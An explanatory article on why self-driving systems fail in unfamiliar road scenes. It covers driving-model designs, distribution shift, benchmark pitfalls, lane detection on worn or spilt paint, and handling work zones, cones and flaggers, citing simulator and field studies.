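# Why self-driving systems fail in road scenes they were not trained on

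## How driving models work and what counts as an unfamiliar scene

A self-driving system is a set of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in traffic. Much of the software consists of neural networks, which learn from examples. Engineers record or simulate human driving, then adjust the networks until their outputs match what the drivers did or what people marked in the images. The two main parts of the software are perception, which uses sensor data to locate lanes, objects and free space, and the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed. Both work best on roads that resemble the examples. On other roads, the car may misjudge where its lane is, steer towards an obstacle, or stop and fail to restart.

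Suppose the lane lines on a two-way city street, with one lane in each direction, have worn down to faint traces. White paint has spilt diagonally across one lane. Further on, a road crew has dug up that lane, and a row of cones leads traffic over the centre line onto the oncoming side. Most human drivers slow down and get through. They can tell roughly where the lane was from the kerb and the parked cars, and they know that spilt paint is not an obstacle and that cones take priority over painted lines. A driving system has to compute the same path, and where the computation can go wrong depends on the system's design.

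### Three designs

The conventional design divides driving among separate modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the raw data. Perception converts the data into lane lines and a list of objects, each with a position and a class such as "pedestrian". Prediction forecasts where everything that moves will go. According to The Robot Report, the system at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, predicts a probability distribution over the paths each road user might take, usually about eight seconds ahead, and recalculates it every tenth of a second. Planning then picks a path and speed, and control turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

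Engineers can train or write each module separately. Perception networks typically learn from images in which people have marked the lanes and objects. Since every module produces output a person can read, an engineer can usually find the one that failed. The weakness is that information can be lost between modules. As Kapse notes, an object detector typically passes on a box and a label and drops the surrounding context that might have helped the planner. On the example street, perception might report the edge of the paint splash as a lane line. The planner would then receive it like any other lane line, without the image that could reveal the mistake.

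An end-to-end model replaces this chain with one trained network that goes from sensor data to a planned path. An early example, ALVINN (1989), took a camera image of 30 by 32 points plus a coarse range image and produced a steering direction. A current model takes in images from several cameras, sometimes lidar data, the car's own speed and a route command such as "turn left". It usually produces waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at set moments over the next few seconds, and a simple controller follows them. Many such models still compute lanes and objects along the way. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts them as end-to-end because training couples those intermediate results to the final plan. During training, an error in the planned path changes the whole network, including the part that finds the lanes.

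Most end-to-end models learn by imitation. Each training example pairs sensor data with the path a human then drove, and training reduces the distance between the model's path and the human's. This method needs no hand-written driving rules, and recordings are plentiful. But the recordings mostly show the positions that competent drivers get into. If the model drifts a little, the car reaches a position the recordings hardly cover, where further errors are more likely, so the errors compound. In reinforcement learning, a model drives in a simulator and receives rewards for progress and penalties for crashes, which gives it practice at recovering from errors. This takes far more computation than imitation and depends on a simulator that behaves enough like a real road.

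Vision-language-action models start from a network already trained on large collections of images and text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the design as a = H(F(x)). The input x consists of camera images, the state of the car and often a written instruction. F is the pretrained vision-language model, and H is an added component, the action head, that converts the model's internal representation into an action a. Some heads write the action as text or tokens. Others calculate waypoints directly, score a set of candidate paths and take the best, or start from random noise and refine it into a path. Developers then train the combined model on driving data, sometimes with written questions and explanations attached to the scenes.

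A model pretrained on millions of captioned photographs could help on the example street because those photographs probably included spilt paint, even if no driving recording did. But the model can describe the spill correctly and still plan a bad path, so Guan and colleagues want such models judged by their driving, with no credit for good explanations. Large models are also slow. One remedy is a dual-system design, in which the vision-language model gives occasional guidance and a faster planner does the driving.

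### What robotaxis are known to use

The system used by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, fits none of the three designs neatly. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini interprets rare and complicated scenes. Both feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. During training, error signals pass through all of these networks, as in an end-to-end model, but the networks also output objects and road elements in a readable form, as modules do. A separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. The large networks cannot run fast enough in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce them.

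Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own. Waymo's system also uses an HD map, a detailed stored map of lanes, signs and signals, alongside its sensors. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive says pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has published no comparison that outsiders could use to check this, and its main rivals argue the opposite.

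Tesla is the clearest of those rivals. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes its system as a single end-to-end network that uses only cameras, with no radar, lidar or HD map, according to the profile accompanying his keynote *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Zoox looks closest to the modular design. Nvidia, which supplies its processors, describes sensor data passing through a perception engine and a prediction module to planning and control. Robotaxis built around vision-language-action models are mostly still planned. The Chinese carmaker XPeng plans to start driverless demonstration runs in some areas by the end of 2026, according to ifanr's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026). Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Nvidia's Alpamayo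 software for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, with data collection due to start in Madrid in 2027.

These companies' designs differ less than their labels and marketing suggest. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Wayve, a British company known for its single-network approach, has a "safety expert sub-system" in its published diagram, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which also quotes Anguelov.

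Whatever the design, a company restricts its cars to an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is approved to operate. According to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox evaluates the safety of its whole system against a defined domain. The domain is different from the range of scenes in the training data. The example street, on a dry afternoon in a city where the company already operates, could be well inside the approved domain and still be unlike anything in the training recordings.

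### Four kinds of distribution shift

A training set contains some scenes often, some rarely and some never. A scene s has frequency p_train(s) in the training data and p_use(s) on the roads where the car drives. Distribution shift is a difference between these frequencies. A scene that resembles the training data is in-distribution. The long tail consists of the many kinds of scene that are each rare but together common, so even a very large set of recordings misses some of them.

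To measure a shift, researchers have to say what changed. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) describe each scene by five factors: rural or urban setting, season, weather, time of day, and the kinds of road user present. They count how many factors differ between training and test. These factors mostly describe the surroundings. Four broader kinds of change are more useful for following a car through roadworks.

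A shift of appearance, such as worn lane lines or darkness, changes how things look but not the road or the correct action. In Mallak and Maalouf's simulator tests, going from day to night reduced driving models' performance by about 31%. A shift of layout changes where the car can go, as when cones close a lane or a lorry stands at an odd angle across it. A shift of required behaviour calls for an action that was rare or absent in the training drives. On the example street, that action is crossing the centre line, which drivers almost always avoid in the ordinary traffic used for training.

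In a shift of place, the car drives on streets where nobody collected training data. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, removed all Pittsburgh drives from the training set of NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded driving in four cities. Two sensor-based planners then lost about 11 points out of 100 on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other three cities. A planner with no sensor input, and so no way to recognise a street, lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

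Real scenes combine several kinds of unfamiliarity. The example street changes in appearance, layout and required behaviour within a hundred metres, and if it were in a new city, the location would be unfamiliar too. If a system failed there, an engineer could not tell from the failure alone which change caused it, so controlled tests try to vary one thing at a time.

### What "zero-shot" means

A test is zero-shot when the model's driving training included no examples of the kind of scene, or of the place, being tested. The kind of scene needs to be specified each time. For example, if a model was trained on many roadworks but none that led traffic over the centre line, a test of that manoeuvre is zero-shot, even though the training included many scenes with cones.

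If an end-to-end model is trained only on driving data, its developers can in principle search the training set to check whether it contains a given scene. They can't do this if the model was pretrained on web images, because the web is full of photographs of roadworks, spilt paint and faded streets, and nobody can say with confidence which of them the model has processed. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a simulator benchmark of unfamiliar scenes, therefore forbids training on its own scenes but allows any general pretraining, since tracing it would be impractical.

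That seems the only workable rule, but it changes what a zero-shot result means. A pretrained model may have been trained on captioned pictures of cones across a centre line, but never on a driving path through them. If it drives such a street correctly, it has linked general knowledge to a driving action without training examples of that link. That would be a real achievement, though a smaller one than handling something wholly new.

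### Why a high score may not show generalisation

Benchmark scores are usually averages over a mixed set of scenes, so a model can fail every unfamiliar scene and still score well if there are few of them. A benchmark may also include scenes that look new but aren't, which is harder to notice.

Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the original version of NAVSIM lie within four metres of a training scene. To test whether this matters, they trained each planner twice, once on the original training set and once on a set drawn from separate parts of the same cities. They ran both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on, though the original training set often included another drive past the same spot. Without such drives in training, the three planners with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, and the planner without sensors scored 1.5 points lower.

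For DiffusionDrive, the planner with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points at places that an original training drive had passed in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. The versions trained the usual way had memorised the places, and even drew road layouts outside the view of any camera. DiffusionDrive's mean score fell only from about 87 to 81, but the share of scenes in which it scored zero nearly doubled, from 5.4% to 10.6%.

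How a test is run matters as much as the scenes in it. Suppose a human drove the example street and the car recorded the trip. In an open-loop test, the model receives that recording and proposes a path for each moment, and the tester measures how far the proposed path lies from the human's. The car never follows the model's path. If the model proposes to steer half a metre towards the cones, the next image still comes from the human's drive, so the error does not carry over. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the proposed path and produces the next image from its new position. The car is now half a metre closer to the cones, which fill more of the picture and appear from an angle that no recorded driver had. The model has to correct its path, or the car will hit them.

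Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same models very differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven models. UniAD had the smallest open-loop path error but the second-worst closed-loop driving score, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had the best closed-loop score, 65.9, despite a larger path error. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.36, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper also cites an earlier result in which a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop scores on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. In most recorded driving, the car continues what it was already doing, so a model can predict its path without images of the road.

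NAVSIM tries to repair this without a full simulator. It checks a four-second plan against rules, while the other cars keep to their recorded paths. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions and DAC for staying on the drivable surface. Because these two multiply everything else, a serious failure in either can bring the score to zero. The remaining terms reward distance from a collision in time (TTC), progress (EP) and comfort (C). Among eight models with results on both tests, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving, far better than for path error, though eight models is a small sample. The exceptions are instructive. SafeDrive, a planner built to be cautious, came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly costs points.

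Roadworks show that trade-off between caution and progress clearly. In a replayed recording, the car moves through the cones at the human driver's pace whatever the model proposes, so a planner that would have stopped at the first cone and stayed there can go unnoticed. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, adds simulated closed-loop drives to its real recordings partly for this reason. But the simulator's images and traffic only approximate real ones, so getting through simulated cones doesn't show that a model can handle a real work zone.

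## Finding the lane when paint is faded, splattered or misleading

Before a system can pass the spilt paint and the cones on the example street, it has to find its lane. In a modular system, a lane detector does this from the camera image. An end-to-end model may not output lane lines, but its path still depends on the same paint, kerbs and road surface. Lane detectors are easier to study because researchers can compare each detected line with the true one. Most of the evidence therefore comes from lane detectors and from driver-assistance systems, which steer ordinary cars within a lane while a driver supervises.

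### From pixels to a lane centre

Older lane detectors look for edges. The Canny edge detector picks out pixels where the brightness changes sharply, and the Hough transform finds the straight lines that pass through the most of those pixels. Worn paint produces few edge pixels, and a shadow produces many in the wrong place. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) notes that both disrupt these methods.

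Modern detectors use a neural network instead. Its first layers compute simple features such as edges and colour contrasts. Later layers combine these over larger areas, so a stripe beside a kerb and a stripe in a parking bay can produce different outputs. SCNN, a network from 2018, also passes information along the rows and columns of the image, so a clearly painted stretch of line can raise the network's confidence in a worn stretch further up the road.

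Lane-detection networks produce lines in several ways, and *LaneLM* (2025) describes the weaknesses of each. A segmentation network labels every pixel as lane or background, which allows lines of any shape, but it must then group the pixels into separate lines. A keypoint network marks a smaller set of points, which it must also group. An anchor-based network starts from preset lines and calculates how far to shift them, so it struggles with layouts that no preset line resembles. A row-wise network finds where a lane line crosses each horizontal strip of the image, which works badly for lines that look nearly horizontal, as they can where a road forks. A curve-based network outputs the coefficients of an equation for each line, which bridges gaps automatically but is less accurate.

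Suppose a network has marked points on the left-hand line. Let y be the distance ahead of the car and x the sideways position. A simple fit chooses a, b and c in the curve x = a + by + cy² to minimise

Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − a − byᵢ − cyᵢ²)²

where wᵢ is the network's confidence in point i. The fit treats the line as continuous, since the curve fills every gap, and as smooth, since a curve of this kind cannot turn a corner. With both lines fitted, the lane centre at each distance is the midpoint, (x_left + x_right)/2. If one line is missing, the software can measure half a lane's width from the other, which assumes that the two are parallel.

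The two open-source algorithms tested in *Drive MN Final Report* (Tillman, Weber and Hudson, 2022) place dots wherever the contrast is high enough, join the dots into best-fit lines, and reject lines that run horizontally, zigzag or cross one another. On most roads these rules help the software connect the dashes of a broken line and ignore a manhole cover. But they cause errors where a lane ends, splits or shifts, and they cannot exclude a false line that is smooth.

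### Weak, false and conflicting evidence

On the example street, the worn lane lines give the fit only a few points, with low confidence. Suppose the usable points span only ten metres, and the points at the two ends are each off by 5 cm, in opposite directions. The fitted line then drifts 10 cm relative to the true line over those ten metres. Thirty metres beyond the last point, it is off by 35 cm.

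The fit may also follow a different line. In August 2022 Tillman and colleagues drove 1,086 miles of Minnesota roads and ran the video from two cameras through the two algorithms. On a road with a badly worn centre line, the software marked the far edge of the oncoming lane as the left boundary, so the detected lane covered both lanes. If the two are equally wide, a car steering for the midpoint of the detected lane would have half its width in the oncoming lane.

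Spilt paint adds points in the wrong place. Fresh white paint on dark asphalt contrasts more strongly than a worn lane line, so the false points may carry more weight than the true ones. A rule against horizontal lines would remove a splash that ran straight across the road, but not one at a shallow angle to the traffic, which resembles a lane bending away.

In the Minnesota footage, tyre marks and crack seal, the filler that road crews pour into cracks, both led the software to misplace lane lines. On one pale road it placed the centre line correctly, which a benchmark would count as a success, but Tillman and colleagues suspect that it had mostly traced a crack seal, because the paint was barely visible.

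Traces of old lines beside new ones cause a different problem. Suppose a road crew has ground off the old lines, leaving pale scars, and painted temporary lines 1.5 metres to the left. Both pairs are continuous, smooth and parallel, and curves fit the detected points of both well, so geometry alone gives the software no reason to prefer the new pair. If it takes its left line from one pair and its right line from the other, the midpoint will be 75 cm from the centre of both the old lane and the new one.

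Choosing the right pair of lines requires other information, such as brightness, colour, cones or the paths of other cars. In one Minnesota work zone, the software followed a bright temporary line even though a person could still see the scar of the old one. It failed in another work zone, where the line was yellow and the road had scars and tyre marks. The drive passed through too few work zones to estimate a failure rate.

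### Scores on clean and degraded markings

Benchmarks usually score lane detectors by F1, which combines precision P, the share of predicted lines that are correct, and recall R, the share of true lines that the detector found. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), given here out of 100.

CULane, a set of more than 130,000 road images released in 2018, has separate F1 scores for different road conditions. In its "no line" category, the paint is missing or too worn to see, and people marked the lanes from context. SCNN, the detector published with the dataset, scored about 91 on normal roads and 43 on "no line". By 2022 a stronger detector, CLRNet, had reached about 94 and 55. Detectors can therefore use context to find some lanes without visible paint, but they still do much worse than on normal roads. *LaneLM* reported an F1 of 82.7 across all categories in 2025, with four points on each lane supplied as a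 hint. An overall score like this can rise without much improvement on worn paint.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested lane detectors on scenes in which something misleads the detector or hides the paint. They built road scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and rendered them with and without 14 kinds of misleading feature. Seven detectors trained on 40,000 clean images, which had none of these features, so the tests were zero-shot. The table gives F1 on clean and degraded images for three of the detectors, and the average fall for all seven.

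| Condition | SCNN | GANet | LaneFormer | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage (cracks, repair lines, tyre marks, guard rails) | 52.9 → 48.7 | 84.2 → 79.0 | 86.6 → 82.1 | 3.9 |
| Traffic hiding the lines | 50.5 → 43.6 | 80.8 → 70.3 | 82.9 → 74.7 | 7.2 |
| Shadows | 49.4 → 34.9 | 89.3 → 73.5 | 90.2 → 76.4 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | 46.9 → 34.7 | 83.0 → 65.3 | 84.7 → 69.5 | 13.4 |

The 14 features don't include faded or spilt paint. Repair lines and tyre marks are the closest to a spill, and they belong to the group with the smallest fall. But each row averages five levels of severity, and across all conditions the mildest level reduced F1 by 6.9 points and the most severe by 33.9. The example street combines two kinds of feature. In a small test, such combinations reduced GANet's accuracy by 8.9 points on average, compared with 7.5 for single features.

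The drop in a detector's score on degraded images is a poor basis for choosing one. GANet's score dropped more than SCNN's overall, but GANet still scored about 31 points higher on those images.

Using simulated images may also affect a detector's score as much as the damage shown in them. A detector trained on TuSimple, a set of real highway images, scored 96.8 on the TuSimple test and 48.3 on the simulated one. Extra training on clean simulated images raised the second score to 62.9. Zhang and colleagues call the gap between simulated and real images comparatively small, because the extra training only slightly lowered the score on real images. But the score of 48.3 suggests the gap is large when a detector trained on real images is tested on simulated ones. It is reasonable to compare scores on clean and degraded simulated images, but not to treat the absolute scores as predictions for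 real roads.

### Why a good image score can hide a steering error

Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of lane points placed within 20 pixels of the true position. Their simulated camera produces images 1,280 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view. Twenty metres ahead, the image spans 40 metres across, so one pixel covers about 3 cm and the 20-pixel tolerance about 63 cm.

Suppose a detector places both lane lines 16 pixels too far to the right. Every point is within the tolerance, so the accuracy is 100%, but at 20 metres the lane centre is half a metre too far right. A car steering for that point at 54 km/h will be half a metre off course in 1.3 seconds. If the next images put the lines 16 pixels too far left, the accuracy is still 100% and the steering errors largely cancel. The accuracy is also 100% if the error stays on one side, as it might beside a long tyre mark,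 but then the car stays off centre.

A lane detector that misses a line in one image scores lower, but a car that kept using the line from a moment earlier might hardly drift. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which tests of perception alone failed to reveal failures of the whole system. The paper's own benchmark includes a "splatter" condition, but this adds black patches to the camera image, which are more like dirt on a lens than paint on a road.

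Zhang and colleagues tested steering in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. They counted a failure when the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. That is roughly the room on each side of a wide car in a narrow, 2.7-metre lane. One of the systems they tested was openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people use in real cars. In the road-damage cases, which had reduced the image scores least, openpilot exceeded the limit in 92.3% of frames. In a scene with tyre marks, the car hit a wall. The 92.3% figure is hard to interpret, though, because Zhang and colleagues give no matching figure for openpilot on clean roads.

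LMDrive, a vision-language-action model, failed in 77.5% of cases with misleading features and 11.25% of cases without them. Four other vision-language models answered written questions about scenes with misleading features, and their average grade fell by only two points out of 100. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it is consistent with the earlier warning that a model can describe a scene correctly and still choose a bad path.

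Zhang and colleagues then put the models on small robot vehicles and built scale-model roads with shadows and surface patches. One robot completed 32 of 40 runs on clean roads and 9 of 40 on altered ones. The other robot's completed runs fell from 23 to 4. The first robot could only turn left, turn right or go straight, and it updated its steering twice a second. A road car with finer control would probably recover from some of those errors.

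The security study *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) found that road patches designed to mislead lane-centring systems could make openpilot steer out of its lane in nearly all of 80 scenarios based on recorded drives. The patches resembled dirt and did not have to look like lane lines to a human driver. The tests mainly used recordings and simulation, and the software is now several years old. The result shows that marks people would ignore can change the steering, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary dirt does so.

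### Production cars on tracks and roads

Field tests have given more mixed results than the simulations. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, a report by Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz for the US Federal Highway Administration, describes tests of two production cars on an Ohio track in July 2020. Car A used a single forward camera to steer, Car B had eight cameras, and both also had radar. A trained driver switched on lane centring at 45 mph (72 km/h) and drove each scenario at least seven times on a dry road, a wet road by day and a wet road at night.

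In one scenario, black tape imitating brake marks ran diagonally out of the lane. Neither car followed it in any of 55 runs, though Car B wandered by less than a foot in every run at night. This seems to contradict the simulated crash beside tyre marks, but the track's lane lines were in place and the false marks were dark. On the example street, the true lines are faint and the spill is white, so the false evidence would be much stronger relative to the true.

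In another scenario, the left-hand line disappeared for more than 100 feet (30 metres) on a straight road. The cars stayed centred in 57 of 58 runs by following the right-hand line.

The cars did worse when the paint redirected them. A solid line on the left closed off the lane, as in a work zone, and the cars had to move right across a dashed line. Car A managed this in 6 of 10 dry runs, all 10 wet daytime runs and 6 of 9 wet night runs. Car B failed all 10 dry runs, crossing the solid line by more than five feet. It succeeded in all 9 wet night runs and all 9 wet daytime runs, though in the daytime runs it first strayed slightly over the solid line. The testers had no access to the cars' software, so they could not explain why Car B did worst on a dry road in daylight.

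In *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) tested four driver-assistance systems on public roads around Minneapolis: Ford's Co-Pilot 360 Assist+, Tesla's Autopilot and two generations of Toyota's system. They drove at 37 sites, by day and by night, though not every car visited every site. They let each system steer as much as possible and noted where it drifted, stopped detecting the lane lines or switched off.

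At most of the plain highway sites, all the test cars drove normally. Poor paint caused some loss of tracking, but the effect depended on the car. On two stretches of Interstate 35W, the newer Toyota system had trouble detecting the lines throughout, and the driver had to steer to keep the car in its lane. The Ford and the Tesla drove the same stretches normally, day and night. A road authority can't certify a line as readable for every car, because detection also depends on the car's camera and software.

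Most of the trouble occurred at ramps and turning lanes, where paint is often left out by design. The edge line bends into the ramp, and a system that follows it drifts out of its lane. The cars drifted towards many of these openings and sometimes drove into them. *Pavement Markings to Support Automated Vehicles* (2025), Minnesota Transportation Research's summary of the study for road engineers, recommends dotted lines across such openings and good maintenance of existing paint. The dotted lines helped, but Pike and colleagues still recorded some drift at openings that had them.

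The test road most like one with old lines beside new ones was a stretch of Interstate 94 next to MnROAD, a pavement research site to which the state sometimes diverts traffic. The paint there leads towards two roadways, one of which is closed. The Tesla and the newer Toyota followed the edge line towards barriers on the left, when they should have crossed a dashed line to the right. At a large junction elsewhere, dotted guide lines for turning traffic crossed the cars' lane. The Ford's system switched off, and the Tesla jerked so much in daylight that the driver took over. Both Toyotas lost track of their lane lines in the junction but did not react to the guide lines.

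Other studies also link worn paint to lane-keeping failures. *Drive MN* listed poor line condition, weak contrast and maintenance scars among the conditions in which lane keeping might switch off. Its team inferred this from recorded video, because no lane keeping was active during the drive. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) found that faded lines, low contrast between paint and road surface, and sharp curves were the strongest single factors in failures.

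A later Minnesota test was more encouraging. Researchers drove a Tesla Model Y, a Toyota Corolla, a Hyundai Elantra and a Volvo lorry through simulated work zones at MnROAD, where crews had removed or masked some lines and shifted some lanes. The contractor, SRF Consulting Group, reports in *Steering the Future* that all four lane-keeping systems did well and switched off only momentarily, but it gives no counts of runs or failures. SRF's *Lane-Keeping System Evaluation in MnDOT Work Zones* says the team also drove through live work zones around Minneapolis and St Paul, but reports no results from them.

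### What kerbs, other vehicles, lidar and maps add

Developers can fairly object that their systems use more than paint to find the lane. Kerbs and verges mark the edge of the road, and the cars ahead show where traffic is going. Lidar works in the dark as well as in daylight, and some robotaxis, such as Waymo's, also have an HD map. None of the field tests above included a robotaxi, so their failure counts do not apply to robotaxis.

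The "no line" results in CULane give a rough idea of how much visible context helps a camera-based detector. CLRNet scored about 55, which is respectable given that there was little or no paint to detect, but about 40 points below its score on normal roads. Context can also mislead. In Minnesota, the software used a real line at the far side of the road and produced a lane twice as wide as it should have been. Other vehicles show where the road goes, but they also hide the paint, which lowered the detectors' scores by an average of 7.2 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

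The case for lidar and maps is stronger, though it rests on very little published testing. In early 2021 Boyapati and colleagues compared a production car that relied on several cameras with a prototype that used lidar and an HD map. The prototype did better on winter roads, where snow and ice often hid the lines. It could locate itself without finding the paint, by matching its surroundings to the map. But the two cars differed in software and level of automation, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the lidar or the map. Boyapati and colleagues also say that lidar has limited ability to detect road markings and that the method works only on routes that are already mapped.

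On the example street, an accurate map would show where the lane runs even where the lines have worn away, and that the spilt paint is not a boundary. But if the street was surveyed before the roadworks, the map would match the old lines rather than the new ones.

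## Following a route that no longer matches the map or the markings

On the example street, the stored map and the worn lane markings both place the car's lane where the road crew has dug, while cones put out that morning lead to the other side of the road. To get through, a driving system must follow the cones instead of the map and markings, even though the map and markings are right on almost every other street.

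### Combining a map with live evidence

An HD map stores a road as short lane segments. Each segment has a left and right edge, a type of marking, and links to the segments before and after it. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) describes one use of such a map as confining the car to legal "rails". The route is a chain of linked segments, and the planner looks for a path that stays close to it. The map also covers places the sensors cannot reach, such as the road beyond a bend or behind a lorry.

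Perception adds the lanes, signs, cones and vehicles that the sensors detect at that moment. A planner can combine all this by giving each candidate path a cost:

cost = a·M + b·L + c·O + d·T

Here M is the path's distance from the mapped lane, L its distance from the detected lane, O a penalty for passing close to objects, and T its distance from the paths that other cars are taking. The weights a, b, c and d set how much each term counts. Real planners have more terms, and an end-to-end model learns something comparable from its training drives. On an ordinary street the map, the lane markings and the traffic match, so almost any weights produce the same path. A long record of ordinary driving is therefore weak evidence that the weights suit a street where the three conflict.

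On the example street, the map (M) and the lane markings (L) both point to the dug-up lane. If the system treats the cones only as obstacles (O), the best-scoring path may lead past them into the roadworks. Other traffic is a useful guide if the car ahead follows the cones, but a misleading one if the vehicle ahead is a works lorry turning into the site.

### From separate cones to a temporary lane

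The perception system has to detect the cones before the planner can steer around the closure. If a parked van hides all but the nearest five of twelve cones, the closure appears to end at the fifth, and the planner steers back into the mapped lane, where the road is still being dug up.

Even a system that detects every cone can fail to recognise that the cones form a barrier. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a vision-language model for driving, includes a photograph of roadworks in which the model located eight cones, four tubular markers and a work vehicle. The output lists 13 labelled boxes but does not record which objects stand in the same row. If the cones stand 8 metres apart, a car crossing the row at 30 degrees has an opening 8 × sin 30° = 4 metres wide, about twice the car's width. A planner that treats each box as a separate obstacle can therefore find a path that passes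 between two cones and ends in the trench.

Software can fix this by joining neighbouring cones into one boundary, but it has to use direction as well as distance to decide which cones belong together. Suppose a second row marks the far edge of a temporary lane 3 metres wide. A cone's nearest neighbour may then be the one across the lane, 3 metres away, rather than the next one in its own row, 8 metres away. Joining nearest neighbours would draw a barrier across the open path. Setting a 10-metre limit on the distance between joined cones would leave a gap wherever a car had knocked one over. Direction helps because the cones in a row line up, and the line usually continues past a missing one.

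A correctly drawn boundary can still have several meanings. Cones may protect wet paint, reserve a parking space or separate two lanes that are both open. On the example street the row starts at the kerb and slants across the lane, which closes it. If the system interprets the row as a divider between two open lanes, the car stays on the side where the map puts its lane and drives into the site. Signs, arrow boards and workers can settle the question, if the system uses them. Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway construction zones in 13 incidents, some of them past ramp-closure signs, according to Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

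Next, the closure has to take priority over the centre line. If the car still refuses to cross that line, it stops at the first cone and stays there. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of driving knowledge for different countries, includes this priority in its scenarios. In the British one, cones shift the lane to the left and "temporary rules override default markings". In the Chinese one, old lane lines remain visible beside the cones, and the correct action is to follow the temporary layout. The cones should override only the painted line, so the car must still give way to an oncoming van.

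To choose a path when one lane is open for both directions, the system has to find the far edge of the usable road, the place where the row ends, and a gap in oncoming traffic. If the planner finds the edges correctly but doesn't account for oncoming traffic, the car can meet another one halfway along, with no room to pass.

*WZPlanner* (2026) trains one network to output the boundaries of a work zone and a path through it. An improved version predicts each boundary at 38 distances, from 1.5 to 100 metres ahead. In the paper's experiments, the network did better when the path had its own decoder (the part that produces the output) than when it shared one with the boundaries. That makes sense, because boundaries mark areas the car must avoid rather than the route it should take.

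An end-to-end model needs the same information to plan a correct path, but its training data may not include it. According to *WorkDrive* (2026), existing work-zone datasets record where a human drove but not why. A model trained on such data can learn to copy a swerve around cones without learning that the cones closed the lane. *WorkDrive* adds written reasons to ROADWork, a large set of work-zone videos, to link the objects in each scene to the driving decision.

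### Reading a flagger or a police officer

If the road crew also posts a flagger beside the first cone to direct traffic by hand, the flagger's signals override the cones and the paint. Police signals likewise override traffic lights, as *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) notes. The system has to work out both what a gesture means and who it is meant for. A flagger may hold up one palm to stop the car while waving the oncoming queue through with the other hand.

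Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested three open vision-language models zero-shot. They filmed an actor making eight gestures, including "stop", "reverse" and "follow", against a white wall from one to two metres away. The models received eight frames at a time and chose among nine classes. Their F1 scores were 0.14, 0.17 and 0.39 out of 1. Licensed drivers also wrote captions for the clips, which scored 0.70 when sorted into the same classes, although the drivers had the advantage of knowing each video's name. One model answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 clips, and another answered "hail" for 53. The best model confused "reverse" with "stop".

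This was a pilot with one actor, and much stronger models have since appeared, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. *SafeGesture* (2026) also objects that the test could not separate a misread gesture from a bad decision about how to respond. In its own benchmark, models must give the gesture and the safe action separately. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) also concludes that reading gestures from video alone is not yet reliable enough for safety-critical use, but it relies on the same pilot datasets, so it is not independent confirmation.

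The alternative is a specialised recogniser such as *RSC-GestureNet*, which recognises Chinese police gestures and outperformed both general and traffic-specific networks on the same data. It was also tested for low light and motion blur. Such a recogniser covers a fixed set of official signals, and a passer-by waving cars around an accident will probably use others.

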